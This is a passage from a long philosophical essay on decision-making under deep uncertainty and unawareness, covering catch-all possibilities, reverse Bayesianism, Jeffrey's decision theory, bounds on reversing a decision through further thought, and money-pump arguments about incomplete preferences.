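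Suppose she has to judge whether nets increase population, whether a larger population speeds up technological progress, and whether faster progress makes civilisation safer. Each answer can reverse the verdict, so two mistakes cancel out, and her verdict is right whenever she makes an even number of them. If she is right about each link 60 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets a chain of two links right 52 percent of the time, a chain of three 50.4 percent and a chain of four 50.08 percent. Her advantage shrinks quickly but never disappears, as Lewis would expect. Now suppose she is right about only 45 percent of questions like the third, perhaps because she grew up in a period when new technology mostly made life better. Her verdict on the three links is then right 49.8 percent of the time, so she would do slightly better by following the opposite of her guess.

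An average record can't rule this out, because a forecaster may beat chance over hundreds of questions and still do worse than chance on a particular kind. Anthony DiGiovanni made a related point in reply to Lewis in June 2026, ahead of the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. He accepts that the forecasting record is weak evidence for trusting our intuitions about total consequences, but argues that those intuitions may track something other than the truth, for instance because the possibilities that occur to us are a biased sample. He sees no principled way to weigh this danger against the record. Someone who trusts these intuitions could say that her intuition about how to weigh the two is also better than chance, but she would need evidence for that too.

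Lewis's practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. In simple cases, such as which hand movements prevent hurricanes, he thinks we can see in advance that no amount of study will give us an answer, so we should stop thinking about it. In complex cases, a week's work might change our best guess considerably, and because so much depends on the answer, that work may be worth more than refining our estimate of how many children a bed net saves. Chappell adds that this advice applies more to someone directing billions of dollars than to someone giving a few hundred.

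Lewis also suggests that if the research turned out to be hopeless, we could treat the far consequences as we do in simple cases and be roughly indifferent about them. But an agent who stops trying to estimate q has not learned that it is 50 percent. With a million at stake, A is the better choice only if q is above 49.998 percent, and abandoning the research gives her no reason to think that it is.

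## Outcomes nobody has thought of

A donor can read the arguments about bed nets and population, even if they are hard to weigh, but her gift may also have consequences that nobody has ever described. In Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, an agent is aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering evidence or reflecting further. So people can be unaware of something because they lack the concept, like the landowner who opened a coal mine in 1700, or because something familiar has slipped their mind.

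One of the book's examples is based on Australia in the 1920s, where an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, was spreading. A conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep paying people to uproot it by hand. She lists two states: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't and the money is wasted. She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. In fact the moth destroyed the cactus, but some other animals that Australians introduced to control pests did a lot of damage.

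### Why unawareness is not a small probability

The conservationist gives no probability, not even a very low one, to the moth attacking native plants, because the possibility has not occurred to her. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the moth will eat the cactus and a 20 percent chance that it won't. If she had also thought there was one chance in a thousand that it would attack native plants, she could have asked whether that risk was worth taking, or tested the moth in a greenhouse first.

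An agent who has never thought of an outcome does not give it a probability of zero, since that would mean she had considered it and ruled it out. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent who learns something replaces her probability for each claim with the probability she already gave that claim on the assumption that what she has learned is true. A claim that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever she learns. But people often find a possibility they had not thought of quite likely as soon as somebody mentions it.

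Economists usually represent what a person knows with a list of states. In each state, she considers some of the states on the list possible, and she knows whatever is true in all of those. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such models have no room for unawareness if it meets three conditions:

- If someone is unaware of a possibility, she doesn't know that it is true, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
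- She never knows, of a particular possibility, that she is unaware of it.
- If she is unaware of a possibility, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Dekel and colleagues explain that the first condition is about failing to foresee a possibility. It can look wrong because most of us can name things we know we don't know, but we have already thought of those things. If someone had asked a doctor in the 1940s what AIDS was, she would have known that she couldn't answer, but before anyone asked, the possibility of such a disease had never occurred to her.

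The economist Oliver Hart once planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. For the proof, suppose he is unaware of that possibility, and call this fact F. By the third condition, he is also unaware of F, so by the first, he doesn't know that he doesn't know F. But by the second, he can't know F in any state, so "Hart doesn't know F" is true in every state. The model implies that he knows whatever is true in every state, so he does know that he doesn't know F. This is a contradiction, so he can't have been unaware of the possibility.

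Weakening the model doesn't help much. If we assume only that people know whatever follows from what they know, then a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. The same conclusion follows if we assume only that someone who is aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it is raining, it is raining."

Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to using one list of states to describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. They sketch a model that separates the two by adding states as the agent sees them, in which a claim she has never considered is neither true nor false. They don't claim that this model is useful, and they leave open whether it can support a good theory of decision. Some philosophers have since argued that the informal case for the three conditions doesn't justify how the proof uses them.

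The theorem is about knowledge and does not involve probability, so it doesn't rule out an unaware agent maximising expected utility over the possibilities she has thought of. But Savage's theory starts from the same kind of list and gives the agent a probability for every event on it. If we add the native plants to the conservationist's list, we credit her with an opinion about them that she doesn't have, but if we leave them out, her table doesn't show that anything is missing.

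### The catch-all

She could acknowledge the gap by adding one more entry to her list, "something I haven't thought of". In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a similar entry for scientific theories, to stand for every theory that nobody has formulated yet. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, credit him as an early advocate of such catch-alls and list several later versions. With a catch-all, her probabilities can add up to one without her pretending that the list is complete.

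In the running example, the 0.1 can be the probability of the catch-all, and x and y are then its utilities under A and B. A's lead of 3.6 + 0.1(x − y) depends on what the agent enters for the difference:

| Value entered for x − y | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 3.6 |
| −20 | 1.6 |
| −50 | −1.4 |
| −100 | −6.4 |

She can't get x − y from the calculation, because it is an input, as is the 0.1. For the other entries, she can describe what would happen and ask herself how much she would like it, but she has no such description for the catch-all. Whichever number she chooses for x − y, the arithmetic will be correct and her preferences will be consistent.

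Some models avoid this difficulty by assumption. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, for example, describe an agent who knows that her acts may have consequences she can't name. She assigns all of these consequences the same utility, whichever act causes them. That makes x equal to y, so A is better by 3.6, but the assumption gives us no reason to believe that releasing a moth and uprooting a cactus are equally likely to have bad consequences nobody foresaw.

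Sometimes an agent has good evidence about surprises. A builder's records might show, for example, that unforeseen problems have added an average of 15 percent to the cost of renovating old houses and 5 percent to the cost of building new ones. If a client's renovation looks 6 percent cheaper than a new house, the builder should still expect the new house to cost less. He can't say what will go wrong, but he has reason to expect more trouble from the old house. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose that agents estimate the catch-all this way, from how often and how badly similar decisions have gone wrong. An Australian conservationist today could use this method for a newly introduced moth.

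So a catch-all can be based on evidence. The builder trusts his figures because he knows what many similar finished jobs cost, but someone estimating how an act will affect the next ten thousand years has no finished cases to learn from.

The catch-all may also have no definite meaning. "None of the above" makes sense in a multiple-choice test because everyone knows what counts as an answer. Steele and Stefánsson argue that to understand the catch-all as everything left over, an agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which she lacks. They admit that this objection may prove too much, since people have opinions about plenty of claims they can't spell out. A patient can think it 80 percent likely that researchers will find a better drug without being able to describe one. They conclude that an agent may use a catch-all, but that rationality doesn't obviously require her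 to. This seems right, so the more serious problem is how to value the catch-all.

### When a new possibility turns up

An agent who discovers a new possibility has to revise her probabilities to include it. In 2013, Karni and Vierø proposed that the ratios between her old probabilities should stay the same when she does this, a rule they called "reverse Bayesianism".

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the idea with the weather. Suppose you think there is a 40 percent chance that tomorrow will be cold and rainy, a 10 percent chance that it will be cold and snowy, and a 50 percent chance of some other combination of temperature and weather. It then occurs to you that it might be misty, which you regard as a separate kind of weather. If you give mist a probability of 0.2, the old possibilities must share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions:

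| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and rainy | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Cold and snowy | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Other combinations | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Misty | not considered | 0.20 |

Rain with cold is still four times as likely as snow with cold. The rule is appealing because thinking of mist seems to give you no information about rain and snow. But the rule doesn't determine how probable mist is. You could give mist a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2 without changing the ratios.

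Often a new possibility does affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. Suppose you had put the probability of an affair at 0.8 and of warm friendship at 0.2. After hearing the suggestion, you could reasonably reverse those figures, but reverse Bayesianism would require you to go on thinking an affair four times as likely as warm friendship.

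A defender might limit the rule to cases where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. Mahtani's pair of examples shows that it is hard to state such a limit. In the first, you are staying at a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing from the shower and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. In the other example, somebody is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The probabilities of 0.2 below are invented:

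| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails, with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

These reactions are sensible, since a possible second tenant makes it more likely that the singer is a tenant, but a new design on the back of a coin doesn't make tails more likely. Yet both examples have the same structure before the discovery, with two equally likely possibilities, one of which turns out to have been too narrow. So no rule that uses only your old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities can give the right answer in both. Unrestricted reverse Bayesianism does even worse. You began with the same probability for "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing", so the two would have to stay equal,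 and the probability that the other tenant is singing could never rise above zero.

Several people have tried to repair the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the change into two stages and argues that we need an account of how the agent revises her set of possibilities before we can say how she should spread her probabilities over it. Schipper (2025) imagines an agent who isn't fully confident in her probabilities and keeps alternative ones in reserve. If a discovery leads her to switch to one of these alternatives, she will seem to break the rule even though she has applied it to each of them.

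Mahtani concludes that you must have had some attitude to the second tenant and to Stonehenge all along. In her example, the singer shouts something that reveals he is another tenant. If this is your first visit and the building looks like shared accommodation, you will be mildly surprised. If you have stayed many times in what seemed a cosy flat for two, you will be astonished. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so something else in your mind must explain the difference. One explanation she considers is that you unconsciously assigned the possibility a probability, which would show in how you would bet if offered a bet on it.

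This could help the defender of expected utility, because x and y might also be built from attitudes the agent doesn't know she has. That is quite plausible for everyday oversights, such as a guest's allergy or a driveway regulation. But Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts. The landowner in 1700 could not have been astonished to hear that his coal was changing how the atmosphere absorbed infrared radiation, because he wouldn't have understood the claim.

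Reverse Bayesianism and its successors apply after an agent has discovered a new outcome, but she has to choose before then. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that she can still plan for the discovery, because she can often recognize situations in which people become aware of new things, even though she can't predict what she will become aware of. They think a modest extension of Bayesian theory can handle this. For instance, a person about to emigrate knows that she will soon care about things that have never occurred to her, so she may rent a flat before buying one. But to decide whether to emigrate, she needs some idea of whether those things will make her glad she went.

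### Describing outcomes coarsely

Part of the problem may come from asking for too much detail. If outcomes must be complete, an agent can't value one without knowing everything that follows from her act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of decision theory doesn't require complete outcomes. In his theory, any proposition with a positive probability can have a utility, even one as vague as "it rains tomorrow" or "my daughter becomes a doctor".

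The utilities have to fit together. If a proposition D can be true in just two ways, D₁ and D₂, which exclude each other, then

u(D) = [P(D₁) × u(D₁) + P(D₂) × u(D₂)] / P(D)

So the utility of D is the average of the utilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely they are. The same holds if we divide each of these into more specific possibilities. In Ethan Bolker's mathematics for the theory, every possibility can be divided further, so there are no complete outcomes.

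Savage was troubled that owning a convertible had uncertain results of its own, since it was worth 20 to Jones in a dry summer and 10 in an equally likely wet one. In Jeffrey's theory this is normal. Jones can value owning the car at 15 without dividing that proposition further. If he later divides it by the weather, the average is still 15, so he loses nothing by having left it whole.

This is a good answer to the objection that expected utility requires a complete description of the future. It also suggests that an agent could handle unawareness by giving a utility directly to "I do A and something happens that I haven't thought of", without dividing it into cases.

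She has difficulty choosing that utility because it is supposed to be an average over all the ways the proposition could be true, and she can't list them all. Suppose she gives the catch-all a utility of 20 under both acts, so that A is ahead by 3.6. For act A, she was vaguely imagining two kinds of surprise, one worth 50 and one worth −10, and thought them equally likely. She then discovers a third kind, worth −200, assigns it 20 percent of the catch-all's probability, and divides the rest equally between the other two. The average becomes 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−200) = −24. If nothing changes for B, A is now behind by 0.8.

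Jeffrey's averaging rule holds both before and after the discovery. But dividing a proposition leaves its utility unchanged only as long as the agent's beliefs stay the same, and becoming aware of something can change them. Steele and Stefánsson give an example in which someone only draws a finer distinction. You are wondering whether a film at your local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that foreign films differ in how difficult their language is. You know that the owner has simple tastes, so you now expect easy language. Because you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than before.

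A defender can fairly point out that coarse descriptions can have well-founded utilities, because we often know an average without surveying the cases. An insurance company can estimate what ten thousand drivers will cost it next year, though no one there could list every way to crash a car. But the insurer bases its estimate on last year's claims, just as Mary had other visitors' reports about the Mystery Closet. Jeffrey's theory allows an agent to use an average she already has, but it can't supply one.

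### Is unawareness just more uncertainty?

In their defence of longtermism, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that unawareness needs no special treatment. We know that our models are coarse, partly because we haven't thought of some of the finer distinctions. If we had, we might have calculated different expected values and made different choices, but the same is true of facts we don't have. Whether a choice is rational depends on the information and ideas the agent has when she makes it, not on what she would have chosen with more. If she knows there may be possibilities she hasn't thought of, she can add a catch-all for them to her model.

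They are surely right that a later discovery doesn't make an earlier choice irrational. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, when it would have been far better to hasten the scientific revolution. Nobody can blame them for failing to promote something they had no idea of. (The violence is another matter.)

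However, an outcome nobody has thought of differs from a missing fact, because an expected utility calculation can allow for a missing fact in advance. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and a 70 percent chance that it is viral. Antibiotics have a utility of 10 if it is bacterial and −2 if it is viral, because of their side effects. Their expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6, so she prescribes them. If a test later shows a virus, she will change her mind, but the 1.6 already included the chance of a virus and the harm antibiotics would then do. The medieval planner's total made no allowance for science. He could have included it only through a catch-all for outcomes he hadn't thought of, and he would have had to give that catch-all a utility.

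In a 2021 talk, Joe Roussos objected that people who recommend the catch-all tell the agent to assign it a utility but seldom say how to choose one. If many different values are equally defensible and lead to different choices, her decision depends on which value she happened to pick.

This need not matter in every decision. Someone with a headache can take an aspirin, and someone choosing a present for an old friend can buy the book she knows he wants. Their acts may have consequences that have never occurred to them, but they aren't trying to produce the best total consequences for everyone over all time. Some critics of longtermism use the term "determinative unawareness" for cases where possibilities the agent hasn't thought of determine whether her act is good or bad overall. In the running example, unawareness is determinative if x − y could reasonably be either above or below −36.

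The critics' example is solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. According to Steele and Stefánsson, even its proponents admit that we don't yet have the science to predict its global effects. Suppose a donor who cares equally about everyone who will ever live is deciding whether to support a campaign for it. Even a perfect forecast of the climate and world politics for the next century would cover only a tiny part of what she cares about. Most of the value depends on how geoengineering would change the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. That risk depends on whether ecosystems become more or less resilient, whether countries fight over resources, and which technologies they become unable to give up. Each of these probably depends on mechanisms that nobody has identified.

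She has reasons to expect that the unknown effects will not cancel, but those reasons conflict. Some writers think that unforeseen harms from technology have historically tended to outweigh unforeseen benefits, which is a reason to set x, the value of the catch-all if she donates, below y. But people may find it easier to think of objections to acting than to leaving things alone. If so, the considerations missing from her list will tend to favour donating, and x should be above y.

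Suppose that the foreseeable effects put donating ahead by 3.6, as in the running example. If the history of technology lowers x − y by 60 and the bias towards inaction raises it by 20, then x − y is −40 and donating is worse by 0.4. If the bias raises it by 30, x − y is −30 and donating is better by 0.6. It is hard to imagine what evidence the donor could use to decide between 20 and 30. She again faces complex cluelessness, but now she has to weigh the general character of considerations she has never seen.

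She could look for precedents. An altruist in 1800 could not have foreseen the modern world, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and institutions that help people cooperate were worth promoting. If promoting them turned out well, they may still be a good choice. But we have seen only about two centuries of the results, and someone who cares about the next million years wants to know the effects over that whole period. The precedent is some evidence, but much weaker than the builder's records of finished houses.

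Greaves and MacAskill think that some acts hold up better than others under this kind of ignorance, especially those that keep humanity's options open. Anthony DiGiovanni concludes instead that an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer any act to any other. The critics' argument is most convincing for an agent who cares about what happens across all of space and time. The Australian conservationist wants fewer weeds in her own lifetime, so for her the argument shows only that she should find out what else the moth eats.

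### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), one of the entries selected in an EA Forum essay competition on DiGiovanni's work on unawareness, treats unawareness as a shortage of time to think. Suppose you know that people who give up beef eat more meat from smaller animals instead, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. Somebody points out that a campaign against beef might therefore increase the total number of days that animals spend on such farms. You may well change your mind about the campaign, even though you already knew the relevant facts and just hadn't put them together.

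An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have seen the overlooked outcome at once, just as she would know the ten-thousandth digit of pi. West drops the assumption that agents see everything that follows from their beliefs. The same assumption causes trouble in the theorem of Dekel and colleagues. He then asks how likely it is that more thinking would reverse a decision.

Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better A is than B, and imagine the estimate she would reach if she could think for ever. West assumes that she can't predict the direction in which further thought will move her. If she could foresee that it would lower her estimate, she should lower it now. Let R be the total of the squared changes she expects from all further thinking. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that she will end up preferring the other act:

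P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If v is 3.6, as in the running example, the chance is at most 10 percent when R is 1.44 and at most 50 percent when R is 12.96. When R is 1,296, the limit is 99 percent, which is too high to be of much use.

The agent estimates R, the sum of the squares of the remaining changes, from how her thinking has gone so far. Suppose the first considerations moved her estimate by 8, 4 and 2, and she expects the changes to keep halving. The remaining changes would then be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so R is about 1.33 and the chance of a reversal is at most 9 percent. But if she expects a hundred more considerations that each move her estimate by 2, R is 400 and the upper limit on that chance is 97 percent. West accepts that his method can't reassure anyone if wild surprises keep coming.

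West thinks the changes usually do shrink, because people are fairly good at telling which considerations matter most by their own standards, and they think about those first. Someone choosing between two research projects starts with how useful the results would be, and may only much later consider which project her friend Bob finds cooler. Bob might become an influential politician in five years, and his opinion might then matter more than anything else. But she has no reason to expect this, and West's claim is only about what she would conclude from the information she has.

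Chess programs use a similar test. In an example West gives, the leading program Stockfish changes its preferred move on the sixteenth round of its search and changes back on the eighteenth. By the twentieth, the same move has come out best three times in a row, so the program stops and plays it. Pedro Afonso, a commenter, objected that this works because engines have been tuned on enormous numbers of games, and that they can fail badly in positions unlike any in those games. West replied that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but he agreed that the estimate of R deserves some scepticism.

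That concession matters because nearly everything here depends on R, an expected value that covers considerations the agent hasn't thought of. If she has no justified probabilities for what those might be, it is unclear why she should have justified expectations about how much they will change her view. The shrinking changes are some evidence for such expectations, but they may also be shrinking because she has run out of ideas.

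West's model fits the beef campaign well, and probably many everyday oversights, but it doesn't cover possibilities that the agent could not reach by thinking. He notes that in the most convincing reversals he has found, people lacked an important fact rather than simply failing to draw a conclusion. This supports his view that deliberation tends to settle down, but it also means that his limit on reversals doesn't cover the source of the most important surprises.

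He classes that remaining ignorance as ordinary uncertainty about the world, and thinks that precise probabilities suit it better. But some of it concerns things the agent can't yet describe, and she still needs a catch-all for those and a value to assign to it. One of Greaves and MacAskill's medieval planners might have thought for ten years about how to help future generations, found that each new consideration changed his view less than the one before, and calculated that he was very unlikely to change his mind. He could have been right about that and still never have thought of the steam engine.

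## Whether having to choose gives an agent expected utilities

A medieval planner who never thinks of the steam engine still has to do something with his money, even if he only locks it in a chest. Many defenders of expected utility think that having to choose is enough to give him expected utilities. Nate Soares accepts that people can't produce precise probabilities, but he points out that every decision is a kind of bet, including the decision to wait or gather more information. He imagines a game in which a player with a gun to her temple has to name an exact minute. No one can be that precise, but he thinks she should still pick the minute as well as she can.

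The argument has four premises:

1. An agent can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is one of her options.
2. What she chooses shows which option she ranks higher.
3. If all her rankings fit together, a representation theorem such as Savage's provides probabilities and utilities that account for them.
4. If they don't fit together, she will defeat her own aims or let others exploit her, so she should make them fit.

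It follows that she either has expected utilities for acts with unpredictable consequences already, or ought to acquire them. Nobody disputes premise 1.

### Choosing without ranking

A shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup is indifferent, and a penny off one of them would be enough to decide her choice. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a different attitude, in which a person has no preference between A and B and still has none after a small improvement to either. In an example from Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, Patricia can become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and an extra $1,000 in the banker's salary wouldn't make banking the better choice. So the two lives don't seem exactly equal either.

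Patricia still has to take up one career or the other, but we can infer little about how she ranks them from the one she takes. Some defenders reply that nobody can abstain, and that she can only choose A, choose B or toss a coin. But she can choose by tossing a coin without ranking the careers.

We could learn more by offering her further choices. In the running example, A's lead over B is 3.6 + 0.1(x − y), where x and y cover what happens past the prediction horizon. If an agent chooses A, we can infer only that she acts as if x − y is at least −36. If we then charge her more and more for A until she switches to B, we get an exact figure:

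| Highest price she would pay for A over B | Implied x − y |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14 |
| 3.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −26 |
| −2 (she wants 2 in compensation for taking A) | −56 |

Four people with the same evidence could give four different answers, and each could be consistent. The method infers a number from each person's behaviour, so the number can't justify that behaviour. Nor does the method give any of them a reason to think her number is better than the others'.

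We also learn less from inferring such numbers than it seems. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Her preferences look circular, but we can also describe her as valuing a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case she maximised her utility at every step. More generally, any behaviour maximises expected utility if we assign a positive utility to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. To say something informative about an agent, we need to know what she cares about before we look at what she chose.

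### What the theorems prove here

Premise 3 relies on theorems that assume a complete ranking, which Patricia doesn't have. Doody notes in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that decision theorists since von Neumann and Morgenstern have often assumed completeness because it makes the mathematics easier, without arguing that rationality requires it. Mathematicians have proved related theorems without assuming completeness, but these generally describe the agent with a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

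*Why you must maximize expected utility* does argue for completeness. Benja, its author, asks what it takes to steer the future in a consistent direction. He imagines writing a formula for a powerful genie that will carry out your wishes. The genie will face choices you can't foresee, so the formula has to rank every option it might face from best to worst, with the instruction to choose the best one available. If two options were left unranked, the genie wouldn't know what to do when it had to choose between them.

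This is a good reason to give the genie an instruction for every case. But someone can write the instruction "where neither option is better, take the first on the list" without believing that the first option is better. The argument also assumes that the agent steers in one direction. A person may want less suffering and more knowledge without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other. She isn't drifting, because she will avoid futures that are worse in both respects, but more than one course is consistent with her aims.

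Benja himself raises another difficulty, which is that decision theory restricts what an agent does in one situation by what she would do in others. That makes sense for small prizes in a laboratory, where she might face ten similar choices in an afternoon, but nobody faces a series of similar choices about how to save the world. He answers that people can't work out every choice in advance and so need general principles. But an agent still needs to know which principles to adopt for acts with unpredictable consequences.

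Savage's theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state. Savage uses these acts to separate her beliefs from her values. For instance, his third postulate is that learning an event has happened doesn't change which outcomes she prefers, and he states it by comparing constant acts with different outcomes.

Constant acts are easy to imagine when the outcomes are sums of money, because a person can receive $100 whether or not it rains. They are stranger when an outcome includes everything that follows from an act, because a constant act with the outcome "my coat is ruined by the rain" would have to produce it even on a dry day. Perhaps we can make sense of this by asking how much the ruined coat would matter, whatever ruined it, but to do that we have to know what the outcome is.

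The landowner who opened a coal mine in 1700 could not have considered an act that warms the planet in every state. Adding a catch-all consequence doesn't help, because the corresponding constant act would bring about "something I haven't thought of" in every state, including those in which everything goes as he expected. It is hard to see what he would be ranking. So we can't use Savage's theorem to derive his values for unforeseen outcomes from his preferences, because the theorem applies only if he already has preferences about those outcomes.

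Von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility has a similar limit. We measure how much someone values a middling outcome by asking what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, she would accept in exchange for it. Suppose a ruined civilisation is worth 0 and a flourishing one 1,000. An agent says she would exchange the unknown consequences of A for a 50 percent chance of flourishing, and those of B for a 48 percent chance. Then x − y is 20 and A leads by 5.6. After lunch she says 48 percent for A and 52 percent for B, so x − y is −40 and B leads by 0.4. She answered whenever someone pressed her, but her answers shifted by a few percentage points for no reason, which changed her choice from A to B.

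### Good reasons one cannot state

A defender can reply that people often have good reasons they can't put into words. Michael Dickens argued this in a 2026 reply to Anthony DiGiovanni. Dickens thinks we should act as if our probabilities and expected utilities were precise, meaning that an agent should either state a number or assume that she could state one if she thought for long enough. On this view, the agent who changed her answers after lunch has not finished thinking.

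Dickens compares her to a mathematician who is confident that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. Nobody can fully explain how mathematicians do this, but their hunches are clearly not arbitrary. The comparison is good because the mathematician also lacks a method for calculating her confidence. But mathematicians later prove or refute many conjectures, so the mathematician can find out how good her hunches are.

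Even then, a large amount of evidence can mislead. A standard formula overestimates how many primes there are below every number that anyone has checked. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that it sometimes underestimates, although the first case is far beyond the reach of any computer. A mathematician who trusted the pattern at least had a great deal of data, whereas someone with a hunch about the total consequences of an act has neither such data nor any prospect of a proof.

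Dickens also argues that the critics would have to give up ordinary decisions, because a person eating a sandwich can't rule out that it will kill her through some mechanism she has never thought of. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches affect people, and that they have long been harmless. Dickens replies that unknown mechanisms lie outside our understanding by definition, and that nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before.

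He is right that there is no sharp boundary and that applying any record to a new case takes some judgement. But people have eaten billions of sandwiches, and the record of what happened includes surprises, of which deadly ones are very rare. Eating lunch is therefore still a good idea on any reasonable estimate of the unknown risk. DiGiovanni draws the line where the choice starts to depend on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details. So the critics can accept that the hungry person may eat, provided she is considering her own health and not which of her descendants will be alive in the year 3000.

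### Trading in a circle

Under premise 4, the agent risks a loss if she refuses to rank her options. Philosophers call the standard example a money pump because a trader could use it to keep taking money from her. Suppose A is a safari, A+ is the same safari with a free dinner, and B is a diving holiday. She prefers A+ to A, and B is incomparable to both.

She starts with A+. A trader offers her B in exchange. Since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she may accept. The trader then offers her A in exchange for B, and since she doesn't prefer B to A, she may accept that too. She now has the safari without the dinner, which she gave up for nothing.

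Someone whose preferences form a cycle wants each trade and will pay for it, whereas the holidaymaker is merely free to accept and could decline either offer. Johan Gustafsson is the best-known recent defender of money-pump arguments, but Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, agree that the pump against incomplete preferences needs more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles.

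The most important of these is decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on the options still open to her, not on those she has already passed up. Without it, she could follow a policy of never accepting something worse than an option she has turned down. Having given up A+, she would then refuse to exchange B for A, and the money pump would fail.

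Benja once thought that some such policy would do, but changed his mind for the following reason. Suppose you want to save as many lives as possible and must choose between two plans at 12:01. It seems doubtful that the better plan could depend on whether you had a chance to decide differently at 11:59, since you can't change the past and the same people's lives are at stake either way.

That is persuasive when one plan is better. If neither is, the policy doesn't stop the agent from doing anything her values require. Two people might hold tickets for the diving holiday (B), one who received hers as a gift and one who swapped A+ for hers. The first may keep B or take A, but the second must keep B. Keeping B was a reasonable choice for both, and the second has only used her history to settle what her preferences left open, though it may seem odd to treat them differently when they have the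 same options and tastes. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a puzzle about a safari and a diving holiday to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still act rationally over a sequence of choices.

The policy requires an agent to remember the options it has given up. A charitable foundation might exchange one programme for another, replace its trustees, and years later accept a worse version of the first programme because nobody remembers giving up a better one. Such an organisation has a practical reason to write down a ranking and keep to it.

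Even so, the trustees couldn't use the pump to decide which ranking to write down. They would be safe if they ranked B above A+, because they would then refuse to exchange B for A, or if they ranked B below A, because they would then never give up A+ for B. The pump therefore doesn't help someone find out whether x − y is above −36, since she can avoid it with either answer.

### How much exploitation matters

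Bales asks whether the threat of exploitation gives us reason to expect future AI systems as capable as humans to act as expected-utility maximisers, and mostly answers no. One problem is that no known money pump supports the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some terrible outcome, and would pay the same penny however small the chance was. Her behaviour may look extreme, but she avoids a risk by paying, so this isn't a certain loss.

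More importantly, working out a fully consistent ranking to avoid exploitation takes effort that an agent could use to learn more about the world, and the calculation is infeasible when the world is described in enough detail. The benefits are also smaller than they appear, because a money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right things to trade. Most people who exploit others use lies, threats or better information, which work just as well against someone with consistent preferences.

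Bales illustrates this with a company board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular, even though each member's are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many still let their boards vote. Presumably the danger is small in practice, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

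These points apply even more strongly to acts whose value lies in the distant future. No trader can offer a donor one complete history of the next ten thousand years in exchange for another. She might still lose out without a trader if she funds a project, abandons it, and ends up with a worse version of it. But she can guard against that by keeping track of what she has given up.

Bales suspects there is a sound exploitation argument for completeness when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves, although Elliott Thornley has argued that there isn't one for AI. Bales uses "preference" to mean how a system is disposed to choose. An agent nearly always has a preference in that sense, since she would do something if offered A or B. That sense may be all we need to predict a machine's behaviour. But the donor wants to know what she has reason to do, which she can't learn from a forecast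 of her own behaviour.

### Two closed boxes

Another argument against incomparability starts with a puzzle about closed boxes, which Hare introduced. Doody describes a version with two holiday vouchers, one for skiing in the Alps and one for the beach. You have no preference between them, and an extra $20 with either wouldn't give you one. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes into which box, and then adds $20 to the larger box:

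| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Ski |

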